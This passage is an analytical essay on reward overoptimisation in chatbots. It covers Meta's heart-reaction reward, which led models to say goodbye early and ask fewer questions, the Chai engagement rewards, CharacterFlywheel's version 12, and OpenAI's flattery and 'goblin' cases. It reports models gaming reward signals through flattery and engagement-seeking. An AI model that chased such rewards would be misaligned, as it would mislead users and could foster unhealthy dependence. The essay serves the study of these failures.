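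OpenAI's explanation of the failure is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. The company hasn't published the results of its A/B test, which compared the whole update with the old model, so even the results wouldn't isolate the effect of one change. To find out what the thumbs reward did, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it. Fully separating the effects of the reward, the memory changes and the fresher data would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes.

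### A controlled test of heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a comparison that varied only the weight on user feedback (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The feedback was the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. They trained a reward model on a million replies, with and without hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would receive one.

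This reward model predicted users' hearts very well before anyone trained a chatbot to maximise its score. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

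| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller rise of 9.7% could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and it should be wider because the researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one user may give many hearts. They also claim to have maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the score.

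The models said goodbye more often because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye before the conversation was ending. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

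Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often. In one comparison, a user says the day is going badly. Both replies offer sympathy and a chance to talk, but the first ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the second says tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources. The reward model scored the second higher. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a question is often the most useful thing a reply can contain.

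Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. It would prevent a reply from making up for being unhelpful by being charming, as it can under a weighted sum. It should stop the model from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello, but it would stop flattery only if the helpfulness reward scored flattering replies low.

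### Rewards for keeping people talking

A company that runs a companion chatbot may care more about whether people keep talking than whether they react to a reply. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested a way to keep people talking on Chai, an app where people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards. For each message, GPT-J wrote four replies, and the user saw the one that a small reward model scored highest. The researchers didn't use the reward to retrain GPT-J.

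They trained reward models to predict different user behaviors and tested each on a separate group of new users. The table gives changes relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
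| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing from four replies is a weak form of optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 0.64 per reply, but with more training data and other settings it lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The reward that lengthened conversations most did not bring the most people back, so even two measures of engagement can favour different replies.

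Neither measure shows whether the conversations benefited people. Someone may talk for two hours because they enjoy the chatbot's company or because they now find it hard to stop, and the reward model gets the same data in both cases. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, but they didn't measure anything that could test this.

Rewarding hearts and rewarding continued conversation also have opposite effects on a chatbot. Training on hearts led to early goodbyes, while a reward for continuing penalises any reply after which the user leaves. A good friend would let a tired person go to bed and stay with someone who still needs to talk, but neither reward measures which of these the user needs.

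Meta's later work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger includes a clear case of overoptimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model, eight of them released to the public between 2024 and 2025. The main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers then tested each new version on users for a week, measuring how regularly people engaged with it and how much those people used it.

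Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, all except version 12. A reward model trained on conversations with users scored version 12's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. But people who engaged used the chatbot 2.9% less, and the regularity of use hardly changed. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, so the difference between the two models' results could have been a warning.

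Nie and colleagues now try to keep this preference rate below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 65% corresponds to an average lead of about 0.6 points and 70.7% to about 0.9. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. These results modestly support the threshold, but it was chosen after a single failure, and the right threshold might be different for another reward model.

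The same project has evidence from human judgements that reward models go out of date. In September 2024, the reward model agreed with annotators on 61% of pairs from live conversations. On three later batches, collected up to the end of December, it agreed on 50–51%, no better than guessing. Models retrained with each new batch agreed with annotators on 63–67% of the pairs in that batch. The chatbot, the prompts and probably some of the annotators changed between batches, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from changes in the chatbot.

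Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, but decided not to use the predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so the predictions were biased towards flattery. Users rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even if it made the eventual answer possible. A reward based on these ratings would therefore discourage a chatbot from asking a bereaved user what happened. The researchers used the predictions only to help select examples for SFT.

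However, the reported success is an increase in engagement. If version 12 had made lonely people use the app more, that would have counted as an improvement in the tests.

### The goblins

OpenAI's second case concerns ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. The setting asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and OpenAI rewarded models for this style during training. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company traced an odd habit to this reward.

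After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in some replies asked to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at first, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. Replies in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy reply therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as other replies.

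The Nerdy instructions alone could have caused this, without any fault in the reward. To check, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was, but 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). Even with only 21, a reward equally likely to favor either kind of output would favor the creatures in 16 or more about 1% of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance if the datasets were independent.

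The difference in reward could have been very small. Under the exponential formula with β at 0.1, if a model rarely mentions goblins, an extra tenth of a point for doing so makes those mentions about 2.7 times as common.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. The same network produces replies in both settings, so training that makes creature metaphors more likely with the instructions can also make them more likely without them. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. For example, if the share of Nerdy replies mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4%, the share of ordinary replies mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to almost 0.04%, which a user would hardly notice in a single conversation.

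The company then describes a loop that could spread the habit. Developers collect a model's outputs and reuse some as examples for SFT. If some of these examples contain goblins, the next model learns to use the metaphor as part of a good answer, whatever style the user has chosen. It then produces more goblins during reinforcement learning, where the reward reinforces them again, and more of them appear in the outputs that developers collect. If each round raised mentions by 175%, three rounds would multiply them by about 21.

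OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that reused outputs passed the habit on. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company doesn't say whether that training also used the faulty reward. OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of the model without the creature examples, which would show how much they contributed.

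It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or an LLM judge, and the remedy depends on which it was. An LLM judge instructed to look for playful language might reasonably count a goblin as playful, and rewriting its instructions could solve the problem. A trained reward model would have learned the association from its data, so developers would need to correct or replace that data.

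OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which alone should have removed about two-thirds of the goblin mentions. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The instruction does little harm in a coding tool. In a general chatbot, it might also make the model less likely to mention animal suffering in a reply about pest control, unless the user asked about it.

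Goblins were fairly easy to trace because OpenAI could search for the word. A habit of telling bereaved people that they did everything right would be much harder to find, because the reassurance can be worded in many ways, is sometimes true, and would draw few complaints. OpenAI published its explanations of the flattery and the goblins after users had noticed them, so reports like these probably overrepresent failures that annoy people and miss those that people enjoy.
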